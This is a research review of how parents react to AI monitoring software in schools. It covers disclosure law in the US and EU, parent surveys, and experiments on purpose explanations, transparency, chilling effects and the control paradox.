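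The National Parents Union's February 2026 poll had less bleak results. In it, 37% of parents said they had received information about their school's AI policies, 47% said they had not and 15% weren't sure. Schools may have communicated more in the months between the two surveys, but CRPE found almost no change from 2024 to 2025. The later poll also used an opt-in online panel, so some of the difference probably comes from who answered. Only 30% of parents in the National Parents Union poll said the school had asked parents for input on AI tools.

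Some schools have no AI policy to share with parents. Morgan notes that in spring 2025 only about a third of teachers said their school had one, though Ohio now requires its districts to adopt one. In the Massachusetts survey of late 2025, 35% of parents said their child's school lacked an AI policy and 37% weren't sure, MeriTalk SLG reports. Even where a policy exists, it may cover only when students can use chatbots and not tell parents that software scans their children's documents.

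Parents don't seem very angry about what schools tell them. In May 2026, 64% gave their child's school an A or a B for communicating clear policies on technology and AI. That was the lowest result of the nine items parents graded, though by a small margin. The question combined AI with technology in general, so many parents may have been grading the school's phone rules.

For *Would You Want an AI Tutor?*, Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and colleagues (2025) held three online focus groups with 24 American parents. Many had learned about AI in their child's school by chance or after the school had decided to use it. One thought the decision had been made "before onboarding the parents". Another had a much better experience, having given consent and been kept informed throughout.

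The parents in these groups were discussing AI tools for teaching. A child is more likely to mention a chatbot at home than a program that runs unseen, so parents may be even less likely to discover monitoring by chance. The groups' calls for more involvement are weaker evidence, because Fuligni and colleagues first showed the parents a video about a framework for considering the views of everyone affected by AI in schools.

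A few schools do more than send a notice. The principal of a Massachusetts high school held a parents' night about its AI policy before the policy spread to the whole district (Vilcarino, 2026, *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*). In Anaheim, California, families, teachers and students sorted uses of AI into red, yellow and green, according to Bellwether. They disagreed about whether someone should ask AI to explain a medical test result, then discussed doing so without uploading anything that identified the patient. A district could use the same exercise for monitoring, with cases such as a suicide alert that goes to a counsellor and one that goes to the police.

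### What the law requires

American federal law gives parents rights over school records, but it doesn't require schools to explain their monitoring software in any detail. The main law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools that receive federal education funding. It requires them to send parents a notice every year. Under the August 2026 text of eCFR's *What must an educational agency or institution include in its annual notification?*, the notice has to tell parents that they can:

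- inspect their child's education records
- ask the school to correct them
- consent to some disclosures of personal information
- complain to the Department of Education

The notice doesn't have to name any software, say what it is for or give its error rate.

The right to consent also has a large exception. A school can share records without consent with "school officials" who have a legitimate educational interest in them. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Under what conditions is prior consent not required to disclose information?* (2023), an outside contractor can count as a school official under certain conditions. A school that relies on this exception must give its criteria for who qualifies in its annual notice, but the notice can describe contractors in general without naming the monitoring company.

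FERPA is more useful to parents who already know about the software. According to the U.S. Department of Education (2022), it covers education records even when a technology vendor holds them for a school. With some exceptions, these records include all information directly related to a student, so parents can probably ask to see stored alerts about their child. Many parents may not know they have this right. In 2025 the department said that many state and local education agencies did not appear to be notifying parents properly.

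The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. But guidance from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, allows a company to presume that a school has obtained parents' consent when the school authorises the collection. This applies only if the company collects the data for an educational purpose and no other commercial purpose.

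The Federal Trade Commission had proposed writing an exception for schools into its regulations. It left the exception out of the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) to avoid a conflict with planned changes to FERPA, and kept its existing guidance. Districts can therefore still consent in place of parents, as K-12 Dive reports. A parent may never see a consent form, even though COPPA is based on parental consent, and the law doesn't protect most high school students.

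These rules may change. The Department of Education planned to propose FERPA revisions in September 2026 that would cover disclosures to vendors, according to Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026). The Senate HELP Committee's *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act* summarises a bill meant to give parents clearer notice and ways to consent to AI in schools. Lawmakers in nearly 20 states backed limits on school technology in 2026, and some of their proposals would give parents more control, according to Prothero's *Parents Don’t Hate Ed Tech. They Just Want More Balanced Use* (2026).

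The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, requires schools to disclose more. A school that collects personal data must tell families the purpose and legal basis, who receives the data, how long the school will keep it, and what rights families have. If software alone makes a decision with serious consequences for a student, the school must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. The regulation's list of required information doesn't include error rates.

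European schools don't always need consent, because the regulation also allows public bodies to process data they need for their official tasks. Parents can then object, but the school may continue if it has compelling reasons. When a school does ask for consent, a signature may not be enough. A Swedish high school was fined in 2019 for using face recognition even though it had obtained consent.

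## Does describing a tool as a learning aid reduce fear?

A mother hears that her son's school records how students write, and she worries that a teacher will use the record to accuse him of cheating. The school replies that the program is a learning aid. Whether this reply reduces her fear depends on four premises:

1. People object to monitoring partly because they think the tool exists to catch or judge someone.
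2. A purpose explanation changes that belief.
3. People who change that belief object less.
4. What holds for the people in the studies also holds for parents and real schools.

The explanation can't work this way if the mother never thought the tool was for judging, if she doesn't believe the school, or if she objects for some other reason, such as not having a choice. Most of the experiments involved workers or university students, so even a strong result may not apply to her.

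### Whether people mind being judged

In the Pittsburgh camera study, people were about three times as likely to allow an ordinary security camera as one that predicted their productivity. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, suggest why judgement might matter so much. Suppose a smartwatch fails to count a woman's bike ride. If she wears the watch to meet her own exercise target, she can allow for the mistake. If her insurer uses it to decide whether she gets a discount, she has to accept the mistake, and she may feel that she has to walk instead of cycling. Her perceived autonomy, or how free from control she feels, is lower when the insurer uses the data, even though the watch is the same.

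Schlund and Zitek expected this feeling to be worse when an algorithm judges people, because people tend to think a person would understand the context. A student who took exams under AI proctoring told a newspaper, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now".

The first three studies compared algorithmic with human monitoring. In Study 1, 107 American adults who had experienced both wrote about one time when AI monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person did. This comparison is weak because the two memories could differ in many other ways, such as how much was at stake.

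Study 2 was a controlled experiment with 157 university students on Zoom. They worked in groups to come up with themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an AI supposedly followed their work. The AI was a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed" that the researchers had created. After three minutes, every group received a message saying it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone inventing attractions for the park.

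In Study 2, the assistant entered the room to deliver the message aloud, while the AI account was there throughout and sent text. The students may have been reacting to that difference, so in Study 3 both the assistant and the AI appeared as a Zoom account for the whole task and sent written messages to the 117 participants.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Human monitoring | Algorithmic monitoring |
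|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceived autonomy (1 to 7) | 3.32 | 2.81 |
| 1 | Wish to resist the monitoring (1 to 7) | 2.93 | 3.54 |
| 2 | Participants who criticised the monitoring | 6.6% | 30.9% |
| 2 | Ideas per person | 8.37 | 6.07 |
| 3 | Perceived autonomy (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| 3 | Participants who criticised the monitoring | 0% | 11.7% |
| 3 | Ideas per person | 7.74 | 6.18 |

The results are consistent. Some complaints were about being misjudged. One student wrote that the AI "wasn't that accurate" because they had been trying to write a lot. The drop in the number of ideas is harder to interpret. Schlund and Zitek had expected people to work less hard to regain control, but in Study 3 perceived autonomy did not predict how many ideas someone had. They suggest that people may find it harder to concentrate when an AI is monitoring them.

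All three studies combined monitoring with evaluation, so they can't show how people would feel about being monitored without being evaluated. Workplace research compares the purposes of monitoring more directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled results from 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. It grouped studies comparing monitored and unmonitored people by the purpose participants were given for the monitoring. The table shows how being monitored correlated with attitudes such as job satisfaction and a sense of fairness. A negative number means monitored people had worse attitudes.

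| Purpose that participants heard | Samples | Correlation with attitudes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraising performance, preventing losses or raising profit | 9 | −0.20 | −0.38 to −0.03 |
| Safety or administration | 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Helping workers develop | 3 | 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.61 |
| None | 3 | −0.27 | −0.59 to 0.05 |

Monitoring to appraise performance was associated with worse attitudes, while monitoring for safety or administration was not, which supports the idea that people object to being judged. Of the four purposes, monitoring to help people develop had the most favourable estimate, but that estimate comes from only three samples, and its uncertainty interval ranges from clear harm to large benefit.

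Workers' attitudes toward monitoring were also better when they had more control over it (a correlation of 0.24) and worse when it was more invasive (−0.17). Explaining the purpose of monitoring doesn't give people more control over it or make it less invasive.

Parents may worry first about plagiarism or the replacement of teachers. *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024), from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes workshops with 72 parents and 36 pupils aged 11 to 18 from Birmingham, Bristol and Newcastle. Half of the parents were excited about new technology and AI, and half were sceptical or worried. At the start, most had not thought about AI in schools beyond the risk that pupils would use chatbots to plagiarise. Many then imagined machines replacing teachers. No parent seems to have feared at first that AI would be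 used against their child, although one later said, "There is a sense of big brother about it all", when the discussion turned to stored data.

Parents and pupils expected some monitoring and wanted AI tools to raise a flag if a pupil looked for harmful content or mentioned something that suggested danger. The workshops were mainly about AI for teaching, so parents might have thought of spying sooner if the subject had been software that scans their child's messages. But a school can't assume that every worried parent fears judgement, as a parent who fears a cheating accusation does. A parent who thinks AI will replace their child's teacher needs a different answer.

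### Whether an explanation changes what people believe

Study 4 by Schlund and Zitek is the best test of explaining what monitoring is for, though it did not measure whether participants believed the explanation. They asked 814 American adults, with an average age of 40, to imagine selling products by phone in a job where either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their completed calls. Within each group, a random half read that the analysis would assess their performance, and the other half read that it would give them developmental feedback. Participants then rated how much autonomy they would feel and how likely they would be to quit.

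The researchers didn't ask participants whether they believed the stated purpose. They had little reason to doubt it, because the employer was imaginary and had no history of breaking its word. A parent may know that the school suspended a neighbour's child after the software flagged them, or that it broke an earlier promise about data. Study 4 therefore shows what can happen when people accept a stated purpose, but not how often parents would.

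The English workshops provide some evidence that explanations can correct a false belief. The organisers asked whether companies could use pupils' work to improve AI tools. Some pupils feared that other people would see their bad work, and some parents and pupils thought that the AI would give their essays to others to copy. The organisers explained that the AI would learn from the work without sharing it, and that each piece would be one among millions. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, this reassured uncertain parents and pupils.

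That explanation was about how a technology works, but the mother who fears a cheating accusation needs a promise about what teachers will do, which she has to take on trust.

Workshop participants generally trusted schools to put pupils first, largely because schools don't exist to make a profit. They had very little trust in technology companies, which they assumed would sell data if nobody stopped them. A claim that a tool supports learning might therefore be more convincing in a letter from a head teacher than on a vendor's website, though the workshops didn't test this.

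More information also created new worries. After a video about machine learning and an animation about bias, some participants became concerned that AI would reproduce harmful biases. More participants questioned the quality of AI's training data as they learned more about how it works. Views and trust fluctuated throughout the sessions. The organisers recorded opinions at the start and during the discussion, but there were no before-and-after scores and no comparison group of parents who received no information, so it is impossible to tell whether the average parent left more comfortable than they arrived. Explanations can also backfire, as discussed under "When explanation fails to raise trust or lowers it".

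Some monitoring tools can't honestly be called learning aids. Schlund and Zitek acknowledge that it would be hard to claim a developmental purpose for face recognition meant to catch unethical behaviour. The nearest equivalents in schools are exam proctoring software and AI-text detectors. Software that scans for suicide risk isn't a learning aid either. The description fits a writing record or an attention tracker better, provided the school uses the results only for feedback. Schlund and Zitek warn of extensive backlash if an organisation presents monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate people (see "When the tool is used for more than parents were told").

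### How far the objection falls

In Study 4, people who expected developmental feedback felt freer and were less inclined to quit. The last column shows the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. It was calculated for this report from the published averages and spreads.

| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | Evaluative purpose | Developmental purpose | Standardised difference |
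|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy, algorithm | 2.49 | 3.18 | 0.57 |
| Perceived autonomy, human | 2.85 | 3.03 | 0.15 |
| Intention to quit, algorithm | 5.20 | 4.34 | 0.53 |
| Intention to quit, human | 4.92 | 4.55 | 0.23 |

For algorithmic monitoring, these effects are medium-sized. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the developmental-purpose group would report more autonomy about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the purpose made no difference.

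Explaining that the algorithm had a developmental purpose reduced participants' objections but didn't remove them. Even with that explanation, their average rating for autonomy was well below 4, the midpoint of the scale, and their average intention to quit was slightly above it. Some of the wish to quit may have had nothing to do with monitoring, since many people wouldn't want to sell things by phone, and there was no unmonitored group for comparison.

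The purpose mattered less when a person did the monitoring. Schlund and Zitek think this is because a person who gives feedback may still form an opinion of the worker, whatever the official purpose. Participants felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a human when the purpose was evaluative, but the difference was not statistically significant when the purpose was developmental. Schlund and Zitek cite an earlier experiment by Raveendhran and Fast in which people felt freer when a tracking device's feedback came from an algorithm than when it came from a human.

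If the same is true of students, "only your son sees the results" might be more reassuring than "his teacher will use the results to help him". The Australian students tested by Han and colleagues would probably agree, since they disliked a teacher coming to help, but the German pupils who trusted their own teachers with their learning data might not.

A more serious problem is that Study 4 had no group that was told about the monitoring but not its purpose. The word "evaluate" may have made one group more anxious, so the gap may not be entirely due to the promise of feedback calming the other. A school usually wants to know how a parent who has heard only that monitoring exists will react to an explanation. The explanation could help about as much as it did in Study 4 if she already assumes that the school wants to catch cheats, but she would have less fear to begin with if she had assumed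 nothing in particular.

The measure of autonomy may also have exaggerated the effect. One item in Schlund and Zitek's scale was about feeling "too closely observed, monitored, and evaluated". Someone who has just read that the analysis is for feedback may disagree with that item simply because of the description. The questions about quitting don't have this problem, and the effect on those answers was almost as large.

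Perceived autonomy was also closely related to the intention to quit. This fits the theory that people resist monitoring because it makes them feel controlled, and that a developmental purpose reduces that resistance by making them feel less controlled. The theory is plausible but unproven, because participants answered both sets of questions in the same session and the researchers couldn't change perceived autonomy on its own.

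The two groups in Study 4 also read about different uses of the monitoring, not just different descriptions of the same use. As far as the participants knew, the analysis in the developmental version really was for feedback. The result therefore supports changing how an organisation uses monitoring at least as much as changing how it talks about it. If a school marks students down for what a writing record shows, calling the tool a learning aid changes only the description.

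#### Feedback and stress at work

Two reviews of workplace research give less reason for optimism. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) pooled results from 70 samples. On average, monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11), and they performed no better. Siegel and colleagues had planned to test whether the effects on satisfaction and stress are weaker when monitoring is meant to help employees develop, but too few studies had examined monitoring for that purpose.

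They did find enough studies to look at feedback, which is what developmental use consists of:

| Outcome | Monitoring with feedback | Monitoring without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.27 | −0.02 |

These correlations suggest that feedback makes monitoring worse for employees, which is evidence against the idea that feedback will make monitoring welcome. However, telling call-centre workers that they are too slow is different from giving students private hints about their essays. The systems that gave feedback may also have differed in other ways, such as setting harder targets. Job satisfaction was lower when employees had performance targets (−0.25) than when they didn't (−0.08). Feedback may therefore be harmless when no target or punishment is attached, but the review can't show that.

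Ravid and colleagues found that monitored people were more stressed both when the purpose was to appraise performance (0.15) and when they were given no purpose (0.19). The researchers consider it possible that developmental monitoring is much less stressful, but none of the studies of it had measured stress.

The results on transparency are more encouraging. People who knew more about how and why they were monitored had better attitudes toward it (a correlation of 0.24) and thought it fairer (0.22). However, they did not clearly feel that it invaded their privacy less (−0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.03). Someone can think that a school has been honest about its software, and that the software is fair, but still feel that it invades their privacy.

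Explaining the monitoring also doesn't give people a chance to explain themselves, which they may care about. In Cornell University's *Study: More complaints, worse performance when AI monitors employees* (2024), Zitek advises organisations to make monitoring more developmental or let people add context. Drawing on a three-round survey of 435 European online workers, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance* that research has concentrated on workers' loss of control and overlooked how monitoring strips behaviour of its context. A school could let a student attach a note to a pasted paragraph explaining that he wrote it on his phone. This might reassure his mother more than another sentence describing the tool as a learning aid, because it gives him a defence if someone accuses him.

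#### What reassured English parents

The English workshops come closest to showing how a description affects parents. When AI was described as "helping" or "assisting" the teacher, parents felt reassured that it would play a supporting role. But this wording eased a fear that AI would take over from teachers, and it may not ease fears of spying or false accusations.

Parents were less sure about AI that personalises learning, even though it is clearly a learning aid. Many liked the idea at first. One parent of a pre-school child was pleased that a tool would collect so much information, because it could then give the child more targeted support. But when participants thought about it further, they raised concerns about the amount of data collected. A parent from Newcastle said, "It would need a lot of data about your child". The educational purpose made the data collection more noticeable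 here, since a tool can't adapt to a child without recording what the child does.

Parents and pupils also viewed some uses of AI differently, even though a school might describe them all as support for learning. They accepted AI that gives feedback on work or marks class tests, but not AI that marks exams, because an error in an exam could damage a child's prospects. They were unsure about AI that helps a teacher decide what support a pupil needs. This partly fits the distinction between developmental and evaluative use, but marking a class test is also evaluative. The harm a mistake could do seems to have mattered most, so telling parents what happens after an error may reassure them more than explaining the tool's purpose.

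### From call centres to classrooms

Very little of this research tested how parents react to an explanation. LuxAI, which makes social robots, summarises a pilot study in which six parents met two robots. Maximus was transparent and expressive, while Flexion was more direct and did not explain itself. Early on, parents reacted more positively to transparent behaviour, such as clear explanations and motivational feedback. But motivational feedback is encouragement rather than transparency, so parents may have preferred Maximus because it was friendlier. Six parents are also too few to establish a preference. If each chose a robot by tossing a coin, at least five would pick the same one about 22% of the time.

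Parents may worry about data even when a robot is friendly. The University of Waterloo's *Exploring Safe Child-Robot Interactions at ICSR 2025* describes a study in which 38 parent–child pairs did activities with a small humanoid robot called NAO. The parents were concerned about how it would collect, store and transfer data, and preferred their children to use it under supervision. Their comfort with its sensors depended on the situation.

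None of these studies randomly gave some parents a purpose explanation for school monitoring and withheld it from others. Each of the substitutes can answer part of the question:

| Study and participants | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Schlund and Zitek, Study 4: 814 adults | That a stated purpose changes how people expect to feel, because chance decided who read which purpose | How people react to real monitoring, or to monitoring of their child |
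| Schlund and Zitek, Studies 2 and 3: 274 people at a university | How people behave when they think an AI is judging them | Whether a different purpose would have helped |
| Ravid and colleagues: 17,512 people in workplace research | Whether attitudes differ between kinds of monitoring across many studies | Whether the purpose caused the difference, since the studies also differed in other ways |
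| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology: 72 parents and 36 pupils | Which words and facts reassure families, and which ones worry them | How many parents an explanation would reassure, or by how much |
| LuxAI: six parents | That the comparison is worth repeating with more people | Whether explanations alone improve parents' opinions |

The biggest difference between the workers and the parents is that the parents aren't being monitored. A developmental purpose seems to help workers by making them feel less controlled, but a mother loses no freedom when software records her son's keystrokes. If she objects on his behalf, she may care less about feeling controlled than about what could happen to him. A believable promise that nobody will use the record to accuse him might then help her more than it helped the workers. It might also help less, because a worker can judge for himself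 whether feedback is useful, while she has to rely on what the school and her son tell her.

Some parents want the school to judge whether students did their own work. A father who suspects that his daughter is using a chatbot for her homework may be glad if the school checks, and could be disappointed to hear that the writing record is only for feedback. In survey results, his disappointment could partly offset another parent's relief.

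A worker who dislikes the monitoring can look for another job, which was the subject of two of the three questions about quitting in Study 4. Few families would change schools over software. Parents who can't leave may complain, tell their child to use another device, or give up and say nothing. So if a school receives fewer complaints after explaining the software, it can't be sure that parents are less afraid.

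Reactions to real monitoring may also be stronger than reactions in an experiment. Siegel and colleagues found no relationship between monitoring and stress in laboratory studies (0.00), but they did find one in real workplaces (0.16). People may be less bothered by a few minutes of monitoring in a study than by years of it. Half of the studies in the Siegel review date from 2009 or earlier, long before schools used AI monitoring, and Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before ChatGPT became available. Public attitudes to AI may have changed since then, in either direction.

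An explanation from a school would also reach parents in a much weaker form, since most would get only one email. Participants in Study 4 read the tool's purpose in a short task they were paid to complete. The English parents spent four to six hours on the subject, watched videos from experts and a government minister, and could ask questions. Those who attended online had a week between sessions to think and talk to friends or relatives, and came back with more nuanced opinions.

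If a third of parents read the email, and it worked on them as well as the developmental purpose did in Study 4, the standardised difference across all parents would fall from 0.57 to about 0.19. That would be a small effect, but the email would cost almost nothing to send.

A direct experiment on parents would not be difficult. A district could tell every family that it is introducing a writing record, then email a truthful explanation of its purpose to a randomly chosen half of the parents, and to the other half a month later. Before the second email, it would ask all the parents how worried they are about spying and false accusations. If every parent read the explanation and the effect matched the one in Study 4, about 50 parents in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If only a third read it, the district would need around 435 in each group. It should also ask parents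 whether they believe the explanation. Otherwise, if the explanation had little effect, the district couldn't tell whether parents disbelieved the school or believed it and still objected.

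## When explanation fails to raise trust or lowers it

An honest explanation of a district's monitoring software may leave parents no calmer, or even more worried. Some may lose confidence when they see the details, and others may learn about something they dislike. An explanation can also reassure parents more than the facts justify, or convince them that objecting is pointless. The experiments on these problems studied online learners, news readers, internet users and university students. None tested how parents react to an explanation of school monitoring.

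### Too much detail

*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes a grading dispute in a large class. Each teaching assistant had graded different students, and some were harsher than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but they were upset again when the instructor announced both the original and the corrected grades.

Kizilcec ran an experiment in an online course where learners graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for peers who graded harshly, generously or inaccurately. The 103 learners received their grades with one of three messages, chosen at random. Thirty-nine read only that the grade came from their peers. Another 34 also read how the algorithm adjusted it. The remaining 30 read the same explanation and saw the raw grade each peer gave and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

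Learners then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could identify those who had expected a noticeably better grade than they received.

| What learners saw | Trust if the grade was lower than expected | Trust if it was about as expected |
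|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among learners who got a lower grade than they expected, those who read about the procedure trusted the system 0.70 points more than those who saw only a grade. This is a standardised difference of about 0.6, close to the effect of a developmental purpose on perceived autonomy in Schlund and Zitek's Study 4. But the gain disappeared among those who also saw the raw grades. Kizilcec concluded that the explanations did not affect trust among learners who got roughly the grade they expected.

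The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The two groups had similar averages after reading about the procedure partly because the satisfied learners' average was lower in that condition (3.70 compared with 4.18). The published statistics also suggest that only about 20 disappointed learners saw the grade alone and about 15 saw everything. With so few people, the 0.70-point gain could be due to chance.

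Kizilcec suggests that the raw grades may have drawn attention back to the disappointing result. They may also have been confusing, since learners who saw them reported understanding the system less well than those who read only about the procedure. Or the raw grades may have given learners a good reason for doubt. Someone who discovers that her peers disagreed sharply about her essay should probably trust the grade less.

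A mother whose son has just been accused of cheating is in a similar position to the disappointed learners, so an explanation of how the school reached its decision might help her. Parents whose children have never been flagged may hardly react to such an explanation. However, the learners were adults, about 37 on average, judging a grade they had already received, while a mother who only fears an accusation has nothing to be disappointed about yet. If her son is accused, she'll need the raw evidence to defend him, even if seeing it makes her trust the school less.

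More detail had a better effect in Williamson and Kizilcec's 2021 experiment, *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing on Trust*. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing is an algorithm that estimates the probability that a student has learned a topic, allowing for lucky guesses and careless mistakes. In the version participants read about, it moves the student on once the probability passes 95%.

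Williamson and Kizilcec asked 170 online workers to imagine using an app to prepare for an important exam. Everyone first read about a simple rule that counts a topic as learned after three correct answers in a row. They then read either one sentence about a more complex algorithm or a longer explanation that listed the data it uses. They also saw a sample student's results, either as a plain table or with colours showing the estimated probabilities. The researchers analysed 136 people's answers after excluding 34, mostly for failing a comprehension check.

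People who got both the longer explanation and the coloured table were more confident that the app would prepare them for the exam and thought the algorithm was more accurate. The evidence that they trusted it more was weaker (p = 0.076). Most participants already preferred the complex algorithm to the simple rule, and the explanations did not significantly strengthen that preference.

The explanations also made the algorithm seem more sophisticated without making people feel that they understood it better, so participants may have been more impressed than informed. A technical letter about monitoring software could reassure parents in the same way without helping them judge whether the software is any good. The experiment also differs greatly from a worried parent's situation. The imaginary app only chose practice questions and wasn't used to accuse anyone, and schools, unlike the experimenters,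 can't exclude parents who fail a comprehension check.

In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to notices about AI in news articles. They analysed results from 34 people, who first read articles without any notice. In two later sessions, 16 saw one-line notices that AI had helped to edit or write the articles. The other 18 saw longer notices that explained what the AI had done, said that people had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

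| What readers reported | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.57 | 10.70 | 10.69 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.94 | 10.16 | 9.18 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notices contained much of what a careful school might tell parents, including human review and a way to report mistakes. Readers still trusted the lifestyle articles less. Yet 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed version, and 8 of the 11 who preferred a one-line notice suggested keeping it short and offering more information on request.

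The samples are very small, and the session without notices always came first, so the order may explain some of the differences. The researchers also excluded six people who missed or didn't read a notice, whereas many parents will ignore a school's email. Judging an article that AI helped produce is also different from judging how a school treats your child. Still, the experiment shows that people can want information that lowers their trust.

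### Telling people something they dislike

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports on 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona. In one experiment, students' trust fell by 16% when they learned that a professor had used AI for grading. Clients' trust in graphic designers who disclosed using AI fell by 20%.

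Schilke and Reimann also tried gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output, but trust still fell. It fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann looked into the reasons. They asked 130 Americans to imagine that an acquaintance who works in human resources had told them she was using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who had concerns about whether this was appropriate explained them in writing. Some found the practice unusual or insincere, and others thought she was neglecting her job. One called it "taking the easy route".

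These objections may not apply to every kind of school monitoring. People expect a professor to grade essays and a recruiter to read applications, so using AI can look like avoiding work. But people don't expect a teacher to read every message a student sends, so software that does this isn't saving the teacher any effort. The objection applies better to a teacher who relies on an AI-text detector instead of talking to the student. Parents who already assume that schools use AI could also lose less trust, because they would learn less from a disclosure than students who thought their professor had graded the essays herself.

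Saying as little as possible may also lower trust in a school. Schilke told Ober that trust falls further when someone else exposes a person's use of AI than when the person discloses it. *The disclosure dilemma* (Long, 2025) found a similar trade-off in an experiment with 1,500 people who read public health messages. People who were told at the start that AI had written the messages found them less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Those who learned this only afterwards trusted the source less, and those who never learned it didn't suspect anything.

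A school that doesn't disclose its monitoring may therefore lose no trust until somebody finds out. That could easily happen when a flag leads to a phone call or a reporter requests the district's records. The public health experiment involved one message from an institution, though, whereas parents have years of experience with a school. Parents who like the head teacher might forgive a late disclosure, while others might feel more betrayed because the software monitored their own child.

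### Whether awareness makes people hold back

A notice about monitoring can affect what people do as well as how they feel. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities, such as searching for information about an illness, because they fear the consequences of being seen.

Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, looked for such an effect among 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users aged 16 and over. Participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic every three days for six weeks, 19 times in all. Each time, there was a 70% chance that the notification and article both mentioned data tracking. For example, some participants read about an abortion ban in American states, while others read about women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared how their data might be used under the ban.

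After reading about tracking, participants were less comfortable sharing an opinion on the topic online, by 0.17 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Their odds of feeling comfortable were also 13% lower for searching for information about it and 23% lower for answering a personal question.

These effects are small, and the feeling of being watched may not explain all of them. The tracking versions raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The articles also differed in content, and someone might find period-tracking apps harder to discuss than an abortion ban for reasons other than feeling watched.

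It's unclear whether the effect lasts. Participants who happened to read more about tracking over the six weeks were slightly less comfortable searching, but not clearly less comfortable sharing opinions or personal information. Most participants got a similar number of tracking articles, so this comparison could easily miss a lasting effect. Festic and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Stubenvoll and Binder, who taught 500 mostly female Austrian students about online privacy and found no significant effect on their behaviour. Learning how data collection works may be less frightening than reading about what could go wrong.

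The Swiss participants answered questions about their own behaviour, but the main risk for parents is that their child will hold back. A mother who hears about the software will probably tell her son, and he may then stop using the school laptop to look up depression. If he has no other device, he may not look it up at all. Some parents would welcome a little restraint on a school laptop, and a school notice would presumably be less alarming than many of the news articles. But a notice could do more good if it also listed places where students can get confidential help.

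### Feeling in control

Feeling in control of their information can lead people to take greater risks, even though giving them control seems a better way to reassure them than describing what happens to the information. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2012), in *Misplaced Confidences*, call this the control paradox and compare it to drivers becoming more reckless when they wear seat belts.

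In their first study, they asked 132 university students to answer up to 40 questions for a new campus networking site. They told about half of the students that the site would publish everyone's profile, and the rest that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The second group faced less risk, because their answers might never appear, but also had less control over publication. The second group answered 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group.

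A second study, with 200 students, also varied who could see the site. When publication was uncertain, students answered fewer intrusive questions if both faculty and students could see the answers than if only students could. When publication was certain, adding faculty made much less difference. Brandimarte and colleagues think that control over releasing information distracts people from what others might do with it.

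The third study is closer to the choices that websites and apps offer. It asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. In one version, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. In others, students had to tick a box before the researchers could publish anything. Students who had to tick a box let the researchers publish more of their answers to sensitive questions. One group could also choose whether to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which would make them easier to identify. Every student in that group agreed to publish all three.

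Suppose a district lets parents switch off monitoring in the evenings. A mother uses the switch and tells her son that he can write whatever he likes in his school account at night. If the software scans the document when he opens it the next morning, she has exposed him to a risk that she would have avoided without the switch. The district would need to explain that the switch doesn't prevent the software from later scanning what students write in the evening.

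However, the experiments varied control rather than explanation, and parents often have no control over school monitoring. The students were deciding what to reveal about themselves, and a parent might be more cautious on behalf of a child. In the first study, some students may have disliked the random selection itself. Because there was no correct amount to disclose, the studies can't show that anyone revealed too much, but they do show that people's caution can move in the opposite direction from the risk.

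Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013), in *Gone in 15 Seconds*, add that simple framing or misdirection can easily weaken the effect of a privacy notice. For example, a school could write three paragraphs about saving lives before it mentions that some alerts go to the police. Even if every sentence were true, many parents would miss the part that matters most to them.

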